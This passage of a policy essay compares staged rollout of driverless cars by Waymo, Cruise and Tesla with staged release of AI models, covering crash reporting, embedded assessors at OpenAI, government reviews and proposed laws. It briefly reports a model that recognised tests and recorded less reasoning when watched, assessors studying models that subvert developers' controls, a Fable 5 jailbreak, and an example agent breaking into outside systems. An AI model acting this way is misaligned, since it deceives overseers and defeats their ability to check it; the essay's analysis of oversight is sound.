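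Waymo's serious-injury record makes it likely that its cars also kill fewer people, since fatal and serious-injury crashes share many causes. Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. This evidence is useful, but it comes from Waymo's own simulator.

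The 271.3 million miles also cover many versions of the software and several generations of car. Waymo pools them because each version alone would have too few miles for a good comparison, so the total is better evidence about the company's way of working than about the version now on the road. To approve a new version, Waymo tests it against acceptance criteria and relies on a safety case, not on the total mileage.

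### How Cruise lost its permits

On 10 August 2023 the Public Utilities Commission allowed Waymo and Cruise to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. A week later a Cruise car collided with a fire engine. The DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet while the agency investigated, and Cruise agreed to run no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 by night.

On the evening of 2 October a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the road and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software mistook the collision for a side impact. The car then pulled over, as it was designed to do after a minor crash, and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour. She survived with severe injuries.

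Cruise's staff met the DMV the next day. The DMV later said that the video it saw ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned about the dragging from another agency. Cruise said it had played the whole video. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate concluded that the staff had tried to, but that a poor internet connection had probably kept officials from seeing all of it. The staff knew about the dragging but didn't mention it. The law firm blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators.

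On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, mainly on the grounds that the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented their safety. Two days later Cruise stopped driverless service in the rest of the country. It also recalled 950 cars to change how they behaved after a collision. In 2024 it agreed to pay $1.5 million for giving the federal safety regulator incomplete crash reports and $500,000 to resolve a criminal charge over a false report. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

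Cruise could have fixed the software fault, and another driver had caused the original collision. Cruise might have kept at least some of its permits if it had described the dragging at the first meeting. Better recording would not have helped, because the sensors had recorded everything. A regulator has to rely on a company's honesty when it sees only what the company chooses to show, and after October the DMV had no reason to trust Cruise's other evidence.

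### How Waymo lost the freeways

Waymo's cars have repeatedly made several kinds of mistakes that rarely cause crashes. For each pattern that emerged, the company filed a *recall* with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator. For a software fault, a recall is a formal notice of the defect and an update that does not require taking the cars to a garage. The repairs have had mixed results.

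| Fault | Recall | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Passing stopped school buses | December 2025, about 3,000 cars | NHTSA began to examine the repair on 6 November 2026 |
| Entering flooded roads | May 2026, 3,791 cars | Waymo limited driving in bad weather and paused service in parts of Georgia and Texas |
| Entering closed freeway lanes | June 2026, 3,871 cars | Waymo returned to freeways in July; three cars entered another closure on 5 November |
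| Entering closed freeway lanes again | November 2026, 4,488 cars | No final repair by 28 November |

The school bus case is the most awkward for Waymo. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* (2026) reports that most of the known incidents happened after 17 November 2025, the date by which Waymo said it had updated every car. This may partly reflect more driving and closer attention from schools and police, but the repair still did not stop the problem.

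On 18 May 2026, seven Waymo cars drove between the cones into closed freeway lanes near San Francisco. Waymo stopped using freeways and filed its recall. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026) counts at least 13 such incidents by then, six in Phoenix and seven in the San Francisco area. Waymo updated the software and began returning to freeways on 29 July, starting in Phoenix. Ninety-nine days later, three cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to get past police cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280.

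On 11 November the DMV barred driverless Waymo cars from every freeway in California and called them an "imminent hazard". Waymo then stopped driverless freeway service in its other cities too. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the ban will remain until Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond to roadworks, emergency vehicles and similar situations. The company can still test on freeways with a trained person behind the wheel. Hale (2026) reports in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* that Waymo had no final repair to offer at the end of November.

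The incidents on Route 101 caused no injuries or collisions, so the DMV acted on near misses. It was right to act, because people work on foot in those lanes. The DMV could not have seen the danger from a count of crashes. Waymo's figures for serious injuries were excellent throughout, but they covered other roads and other kinds of failure.

The ban was also much narrower than the one on Cruise. Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026) notes that the DMV adopted rules in April 2026 that let it restrict part of a company's operations. Waymo therefore kept its service on ordinary streets, which provides more than half a million trips a week. Regulators are probably more willing to act early when they can bar a company from one type of road than when they have to shut down its whole service.

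The DMV has not said how many miles or tests would be enough to lift the ban. Waymo could stage closures with different layouts of cones, signs and lights, much as the developer in the running example stages tasks in which the agent finds a password. Handling 300 closures without a mistake would put the upper bound on the error rate at 1 per cent. That is still too high for a large fleet that meets closures every night, so Waymo would need to test thousands of closures, many of them in simulation. Waymo should also be able to explain why the July repair failed.

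### Tesla removes its monitors

Tesla opened a small robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in the front passenger seat of each car to step in if necessary. Geo News' *Elon Musk's Tesla robotaxi expanded to Austin without human safety drivers* reports that Tesla tested cars with empty front seats in December and began to carry passengers without an on-board monitor in January 2026. Only a few cars ran without a monitor at first. Hurd (2026), in *The Tesla Robotaxis Roaming Austin ‘Without Safety Monitors’*, found that employees were following these cars in other vehicles.

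A following car is a reasonable intermediate step. The passenger gets the service in its eventual form, and somebody is nearby if the car gets stuck. But a person in another vehicle may not be able to brake the driverless car in time, so these trips were less supervised than earlier trips and more supervised than a normal taxi service. A company should count the miles from each of the three kinds of trip separately.

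By 20 August the Austin fleet appeared to be running without monitors (Bonk, 2026, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*). Tesla said on 3 September that its cars had covered more than a million miles without supervision, up from 380,000 in late July (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*). It announced this total at the launch of its Cybercab, a car designed as a robotaxi, and NHTSA opened an investigation of the car the next day.

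Waymo published its crash record when it reached its first million driverless miles. A mileage total alone is not evidence of safety. Even if Tesla's first million miles had included no injuries, the upper bound on its injury crash rate would be 3.0 per million miles, only slightly below the 3.25 that Waymo estimates for human drivers on the Austin streets Waymo uses. Tesla drove most of its first million miles in about six weeks, so it had little time to study one stage before starting the next.

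### What companies have to report

Most of the crash evidence exists because of a federal order, NHTSA's 2021 Standing General Order. It requires companies to report crashes in which an automated driving system was in use within 30 seconds of the impact, even if somebody else was at fault. In June 2025 NHTSA amended the order and extended the deadline for reporting the most serious crashes from one day to five. The new form left out the postcode of the crash, which researchers need for local comparisons, but NHTSA restored it that September.

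The order does not require companies to publish their mileage, which is needed to calculate a crash rate, though Waymo publishes its own voluntarily. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the mix of crash types, such as the share that happen at intersections, for every company that files reports. This can show what a system is relatively bad at, but not whether it is safe, because a company with twice as many crashes of every type would have the same mix.

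The order also misses problems that do not end in a crash. In March 2026, a Waymo blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin. Such delays rarely appear in the federal data, according to The Verge Today (2026). CBT News reports that the IIHS concluded in July that the current system cannot support large-scale monitoring of driverless cars.

UN vehicle rules, which European countries and Japan apply, are broader on this point. Regulation 157, which has covered automated lane-keeping since 2021, requires manufacturers to monitor safety-relevant incidents after cars are sold and report critical ones to the authority that approved the system. In January 2026, a UN working group approved a draft regulation for automated driving in general. It would require manufacturers to check their safety case against evidence from the road, report serious occurrences promptly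 and send regular summaries. The UN body that adopts vehicle rules was due to vote on the draft in June, but even if adopted then, it could not take effect before early 2027, so authorities have no reports under it yet. The United States does not use the UN's approval system.

### How much of this AI developers can copy

Staged release has worked fairly well for driverless cars, at least on ordinary streets. Waymo expanded over several years, its injury rate is much lower than human drivers', and regulators stopped two companies before the harm became widespread. General-purpose AI lacks some of the conditions that made this possible.

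Miles are a crude unit, but anyone can count them. An AI agent's tasks are harder to compare, because one may be a spelling check and another three days of programming, and one developer's million tasks may be much riskier than another's. For most kinds of AI, outsiders have no usage figure equivalent to mileage, and even with mileage, it is hard for them to calculate a meaningful incident rate. For example, *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) calculates 1.67 incidents per million autonomous miles, close to the 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles for human drivers. But its incidents come from several places and include near misses, while its miles come only from California. It also compares incidents that each involve a driverless car with the number of human crashes, rather than the number of vehicles in those crashes, which makes human drivers look safer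 by comparison.

Police forces and insurers have recorded human crashes for decades, so Waymo can compare its cars with human drivers. Nobody has similar records of how often office workers log in to accounts they have no right to use. The developer in the running example could give the same thousand tasks to people and to its agent, but this would produce a decent baseline only for common mistakes, not for events as rare as one in a million. The developer therefore sets its tolerance by judging how much harm is acceptable, without a human record to support it.

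Crashes are also hard to hide. They leave damaged cars, injured people and police reports. A stranger's video of the Waymo on Interstate 280 had more than 3.3 million views. An unauthorised login, by contrast, may leave only an entry in a log that nobody reads. AI developers would have to report such events themselves, and the Cruise case suggests they should face penalties for incomplete reports.

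Waymo owns its whole fleet, so it could limit driving in bad weather on the same day that one car entered a flood. A developer that hosts its agent can restrict it just as fast. Barring an agent from one kind of work, such as payroll, is harder than barring cars from freeways, because payroll records can turn up in the middle of any task, whereas the road a car is on is always known. Removing a tool or a permission is easier, and a developer could agree with its customers in advance which ones it will switch off after a near miss.

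## Who decides on each stage

California's DMV could take Waymo off the freeways because driverless cars need a permit from it, but an AI developer in the United States doesn't need a permit to go from 20 customers to the whole public. In the running example, the release authority works for the company that stands to gain revenue from the release. Other arrangements let outsiders examine the evidence or stop the release.

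| Arrangement | Who sees the evidence | Who can stop a stage | Who bears the cost of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer alone | Its staff, and the public if it publishes | Its management | The developer, and customers who have to wait |
| The developer with outside assessors | The assessors too, within the access the developer grants | Still its management, although a critical report may embarrass it | The same people, and the developer spends staff time on the assessors |
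| A government with informal influence | Officials, as far as the developer shares it | The developer on paper, often the government in practice | The developer, and customers whom the government has not approved |
| A regulator with legal power | The regulator, which can demand what the law entitles it to | The regulator or a court | The developer and its customers, while taxpayers fund the regulator |

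The last column leaves out the people who are harmed if a stage starts too early, such as the owner of a server that the agent breaks into. They have no say in the developer's meetings, which is the best reason to involve someone other than the developer in the decision.

### The developer alone

A developer knows its system better than anyone and can act within minutes. OpenAI restored the old GPT-4o without a regulator's order. Most large developers have also written down when they would stop. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the policies of twelve companies and finds that nine include conditions for halting a release and eight for halting development. Typically, the company promises to stop if a dangerous ability appears before it has adequate safeguards. But the company judges both the ability and the safeguards, and all twelve policies allow for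 later changes, so a company can rewrite a condition that would otherwise require it to stop.

The developer also has commercial reasons to relax limits early. In *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, Rodriguez (2026) points out that while one company waits, its competitors can win customers, investors and researchers with a better model. She reports that OpenAI changed its safety framework in 2025 to say that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protections. This makes some sense for OpenAI, since its caution does less good when an equally dangerous model is already on sale. But if every developer had the same clause, the least careful one could set the standard for all.

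According to Rodriguez, who is arguing for a slowdown, the researchers who tested Astra told OpenAI that they could not determine whether it was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. About half the time, the model recognized that it was being tested, and it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that somebody was reading it. A release authority that required positive evidence of safety would have held Astra back, even though inconclusive tests don't prove that a model is dangerous.

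It is hard to judge how much a delay hurts a company. Amodei calls Anthropic's six-week training delay "substantial", because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If a company leads by three months, six weeks is half its lead. But Anthropic's investors did not seem worried. WPXI reports that the company raised $81 billion when it went public on 19 November 2026, and that its shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day it announced the delay. One day's share price is weak evidence, though, and Anthropic was delaying training rather than the release of a finished product.

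A developer can reduce the commercial pressure to approve a release by giving the decision to someone whose pay doesn't depend on sales. Britain's armed forces have one official recommend an aircraft's release and another sign it. A company can divide the decision the same way, but both people will still work under the same chief executive.

### Assessors inside OpenAI

After the attack on Hugging Face, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September 2026 that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" to the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four organisations. ITPro reports that OpenAI linked the programme to its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement between AI companies and the government.

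Six Apollo Research staff will work inside OpenAI for four months, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will examine whether training encourages models to subvert their developers' controls, whether tests can provoke this, whether it happens during internal use, and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. METR will search OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run for misbehaviour that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks to assess the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will help monitor and debug training runs, mainly to benefit OpenAI's own researchers.

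Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms with unusual openness. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on each request for further access. OpenAI can also ask Transluce to redact confidential information, and Transluce may not publish results on models that only OpenAI's employees use. Transluce takes no payment. It will publish which requests OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions, and it will give the unredacted report to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also take disagreements to that committee, but the terms it describes would not let it stop a release.

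Apollo's terms also restrict what it may publish from conversations with OpenAI employees. It may publish what it learns only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so, but an assessor who hears about a fault in conversation may still be unable to report the fault itself.

Many safety researchers think this falls well short of Altman's promise, and Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, objects that the assessors have narrow assignments, that only two of the organisations seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety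 researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired, had been its technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. He called the September promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to withdraw quietly.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that an investigation cannot be independent if the company under investigation controls so much of it. The magazine discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright. Zvi Mowshowitz points out on his blog, thezvi, that none of the four assignments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. This may be the most important gap, and filling it for a staged release would mean checking whether the release authority applied the gate criteria as written.

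OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors could ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Its head of frontier assurances, Lama Ahmad, said the assessors were getting deep access to the tools and models that mattered most for checking its safety claims.

Despite these limits, the programme is a large improvement on what came before. Three researchers spent six days on site investigating the Hugging Face attack, or 18 working days between them, and had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that they considered much less reliable than people. Apollo's team alone will spend about 500 working days at OpenAI.

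Timing may be a bigger problem than staff numbers. OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Astra after 75 days, so a model could be replaced before a four-month assessment of it ends. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September 2026 paper from a research organisation, recommends continuous assessment and detailed public reports at least every quarter. That seems the right model for staged releases, because an assessor already in place at a gate can examine the evidence before the decision, instead of only criticising it in a report three months later.

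Even good access does not guarantee a useful assessment. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), by the digital rights group CDT, warns that a badly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than people. For example, a developer might advertise that outside experts had examined its model without mentioning that they examined only one training run.

OpenAI's guidelines on safety cases have a similar limit, because they concern training. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties a safety case to deployment in a given context. An argument that OpenAI can train a model safely might depend on the model having no internet connection, and would then establish little about releasing the finished model to customers who connect it to their email. The developer in the running example would need a separate case for each stage, and an assessor would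 need to see them all.

### What the US government did in June and July 2026

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on reviewing advanced AI models before release. The Los Angeles Times article *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* reports that the order let the government examine a model's national security risks for up to 30 days before its public release. The order called participation voluntary. The government and the companies had 60 days to write the details, but two disputes arose before they had finished.

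Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Within days the government directed it to stop foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using them. Anthropic took both models offline for everyone, presumably because it had no reliable way to check each user's nationality. They stayed offline for nearly three weeks.

The government cited national security. Anthropic believed that officials had acted after learning of a way to jailbreak Fable 5, according to NDTV Profit. Officials had been worried since Anthropic warned in the spring that Mythos could find software flaws for attackers to exploit. David Sacks, who co-leads Trump's council of science and technology advisers, complained that Amodei had come to Washington and "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon", though Sacks conceded that there was some truth in the claim.

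Many security experts thought the government had overreacted. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research on Fable and found no risks beyond those of other public models, including Chinese ones. He said almost nobody in the cybersecurity industry believed the action had a factual basis.

This is a strong objection if his comparison is right, because closing Fable would then have taken a tool from defenders while leaving attackers with equivalent ones. Outsiders cannot easily check the comparison, since the government's evidence about the jailbreak is not public. It is also unclear what kind of jailbreak would justify a suspension. Anthropic had already said that probably nobody could prevent all jailbreaks, so finding one was to be expected. The case for suspension depended on how much harm the jailbreak allowed, and the government and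 the companies had not yet agreed on how to measure that.

On 26 June OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 Sol, but at the administration's request it limited the model to about 20 partners the government had approved. OpenAI argued that this process should not become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from users, companies, cyber defenders and partners abroad. It complied because it thought this was the best way to reach a broader release within weeks. OpenAI made the model generally available on 9 July, 13 days after introducing it.

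OpenAI also gave safety reasons for a phased release on the same day that it cited the government's request. It said the model was below the company's own risk threshold and better at finding and repairing flaws than at carrying out attacks, but that other tools might make it more dangerous in ways the company could not foresee. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how long the preview would have lasted without the government's request. When a government exerts influence informally, it is hard to know whom to hold responsible for a stage that is too long or too short.

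OpenAI was legally free to refuse the request, but it had just seen its rival lose its two best models for two weeks, and few companies would have refused in that position. An informal system can at least move quickly, and in June there was no federal AI law to act under. But such a system gives little protection to a company on bad terms with the government. Anthropic was already suing over the Pentagon's decision to designate it a national security risk. Even if officials treated both companies fairly, they had no published criteria to show it.

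### Does a limited release favour insiders?

OpenAI's complaint about its own preview applies to limited releases in general. The first users get a better tool than their competitors have, and they are often large companies that already know the developer.

The size of this advantage depends mostly on how long the stage lasts. In the running example, each of the 20 organisations runs about 2,000 tasks a day. If each task saves 15 minutes, an organisation gains 6,500 hours of work over the 13-day trial. This helps the organisation but is unlikely to ruin a competitor. Over 75 days it would gain 37,500 hours, or roughly 20 years of one person's work.

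The advantage of early access can be greater in cybersecurity, where companies that have it repair their products while smaller rivals stay exposed. Giving defenders a head start is a good reason to limit access at first, but not to keep everyone else waiting after those repairs are finished.

Government approval adds a risk of favouritism. OpenAI did not name its 20 partners when the preview began, so outsiders could not tell whether officials had favoured large contractors or political friends. It might have had legitimate reasons, since a public list would give attackers targets. A developer could instead publish its selection criteria, the number of applicants and the kinds of organisation it admitted, and let an assessor check the names. Choosing some users at random, as in the gate document, would be fairer and produce better evidence.

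### What the law already requires

The European Union has the broadest binding rules. Under its AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system, such as software for ranking job applicants, must monitor the system after it reaches the market and report serious incidents. The EU has postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for systems in listed fields such as employment, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. The developer in the running example would probably not have these duties if its agent did ordinary office work, but it would if it sold the agent for choosing whom to hire.

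Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had separate duties to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission does not approve releases beforehand, so the developer still decides on each stage, but the Commission can tighten the limits afterwards.

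California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a safety framework, including the thresholds at which it considers a model's abilities potentially catastrophic. The developer must also describe how it uses outside assessors, but the law does not require an independent audit or let the state veto a release. The state can still enforce the commitments a developer publishes, which may lead developers to promise less. OpenAI (2026) says its Preparedness Framework includes internal practices that go beyond the law, and it published a separate governance framework to explain how it meets the Californian and European requirements.

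Congress has not passed a comparable federal law. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes several bills. The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", and would create a position for an official to license independent assessors. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to maintain a way to shut down advanced systems.

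### Amodei's proposals

On 30 November 2026 Amodei proposed going further. Developers would have to assess the risks of a new frontier model before training it, using it internally or selling it. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test it, and regulators could block its training, internal use or release if the risks were unacceptable. Evaluators would work inside the companies with employee-like access. The law would also require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model could help develop its successors, and would stop models whose abilities passed set thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

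This would require a legal check before internal deployment, which the rules on commercial releases largely do not cover. It would also address commercial pressure better than voluntary promises do, since every company would have to wait under the same rules. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) adds that states could impose stricter rules, and that companies would remain liable for harm even if they had complied.

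Anthropic had offered Congress a much weaker draft bill six weeks earlier. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the bill would let the government block a model only to avert a foreseeable and imminent disaster that would cause more than $1 billion in damage or kill or badly hurt more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's controls. Only a federal judge could halt the model, at the Commerce Department's request. Outside evaluators would have to report such a risk within 72 hours.

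Under that bill, the government could not have suspended Fable 5 by directive. A judge would have had to examine the evidence, which would have answered Stamos's complaint. But the bill's threshold is too high for most decisions in a staged release: the developer's agent could break into ten outside systems a day and still be far below it. The draft would also override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). That provision is in some tension with Amodei's later support for stricter state rules.

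Trump's main argument against strict regulation is that it would slow the United States while China catches up. Amodei shares the worry about China, which is one reason he rejects a complete pause. He would tighten export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, and cut off China's remote access to data centres. He puts the American lead at six to 12 months. A six-week delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of that, so the United States could stay ahead after one such delay, but not if it delayed every model, unless the controls also slowed China down.

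The rules could also work badly. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues support preparing for a slowdown but warn against a regulatory system that officials could misuse or that concentrates power in a few companies. Anthropic's June framework would exempt smaller developers. It covers only companies that have very large models and either annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion. That protects start-ups, but a power to block internal research would still give officials great influence over the companies covered. The events of June are a reason to want published criteria and a quick way to appeal.

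Other critics think Amodei asks for too little. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* quotes Representative Greg Casar, who wants to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control". Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports much of the plan but doubts that a law could specify risk reports well enough to stop a determined company from gaming them. His objection is weaker where the law requires figures that can be checked. For each stage, a regulator could require a company to report the exposure, the number of serious events and the measured detection rate, and have an assessor check them against the logs. A company could still lie, but it would have to falsify records instead of writing a vague report.

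A strong federal law is unlikely soon. Wiblin reports in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that the Democrats won 56 Senate seats and at least 250 House seats in November. Overriding a presidential veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, so even a united Democratic party would need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives. Wiblin thinks narrower measures have a better chance, such as protecting whistleblowers and requiring companies to report incidents to Congress. Required incident reports would be especially useful for staged releases, because a developer that decides alone can leave out important information, as Cruise did.
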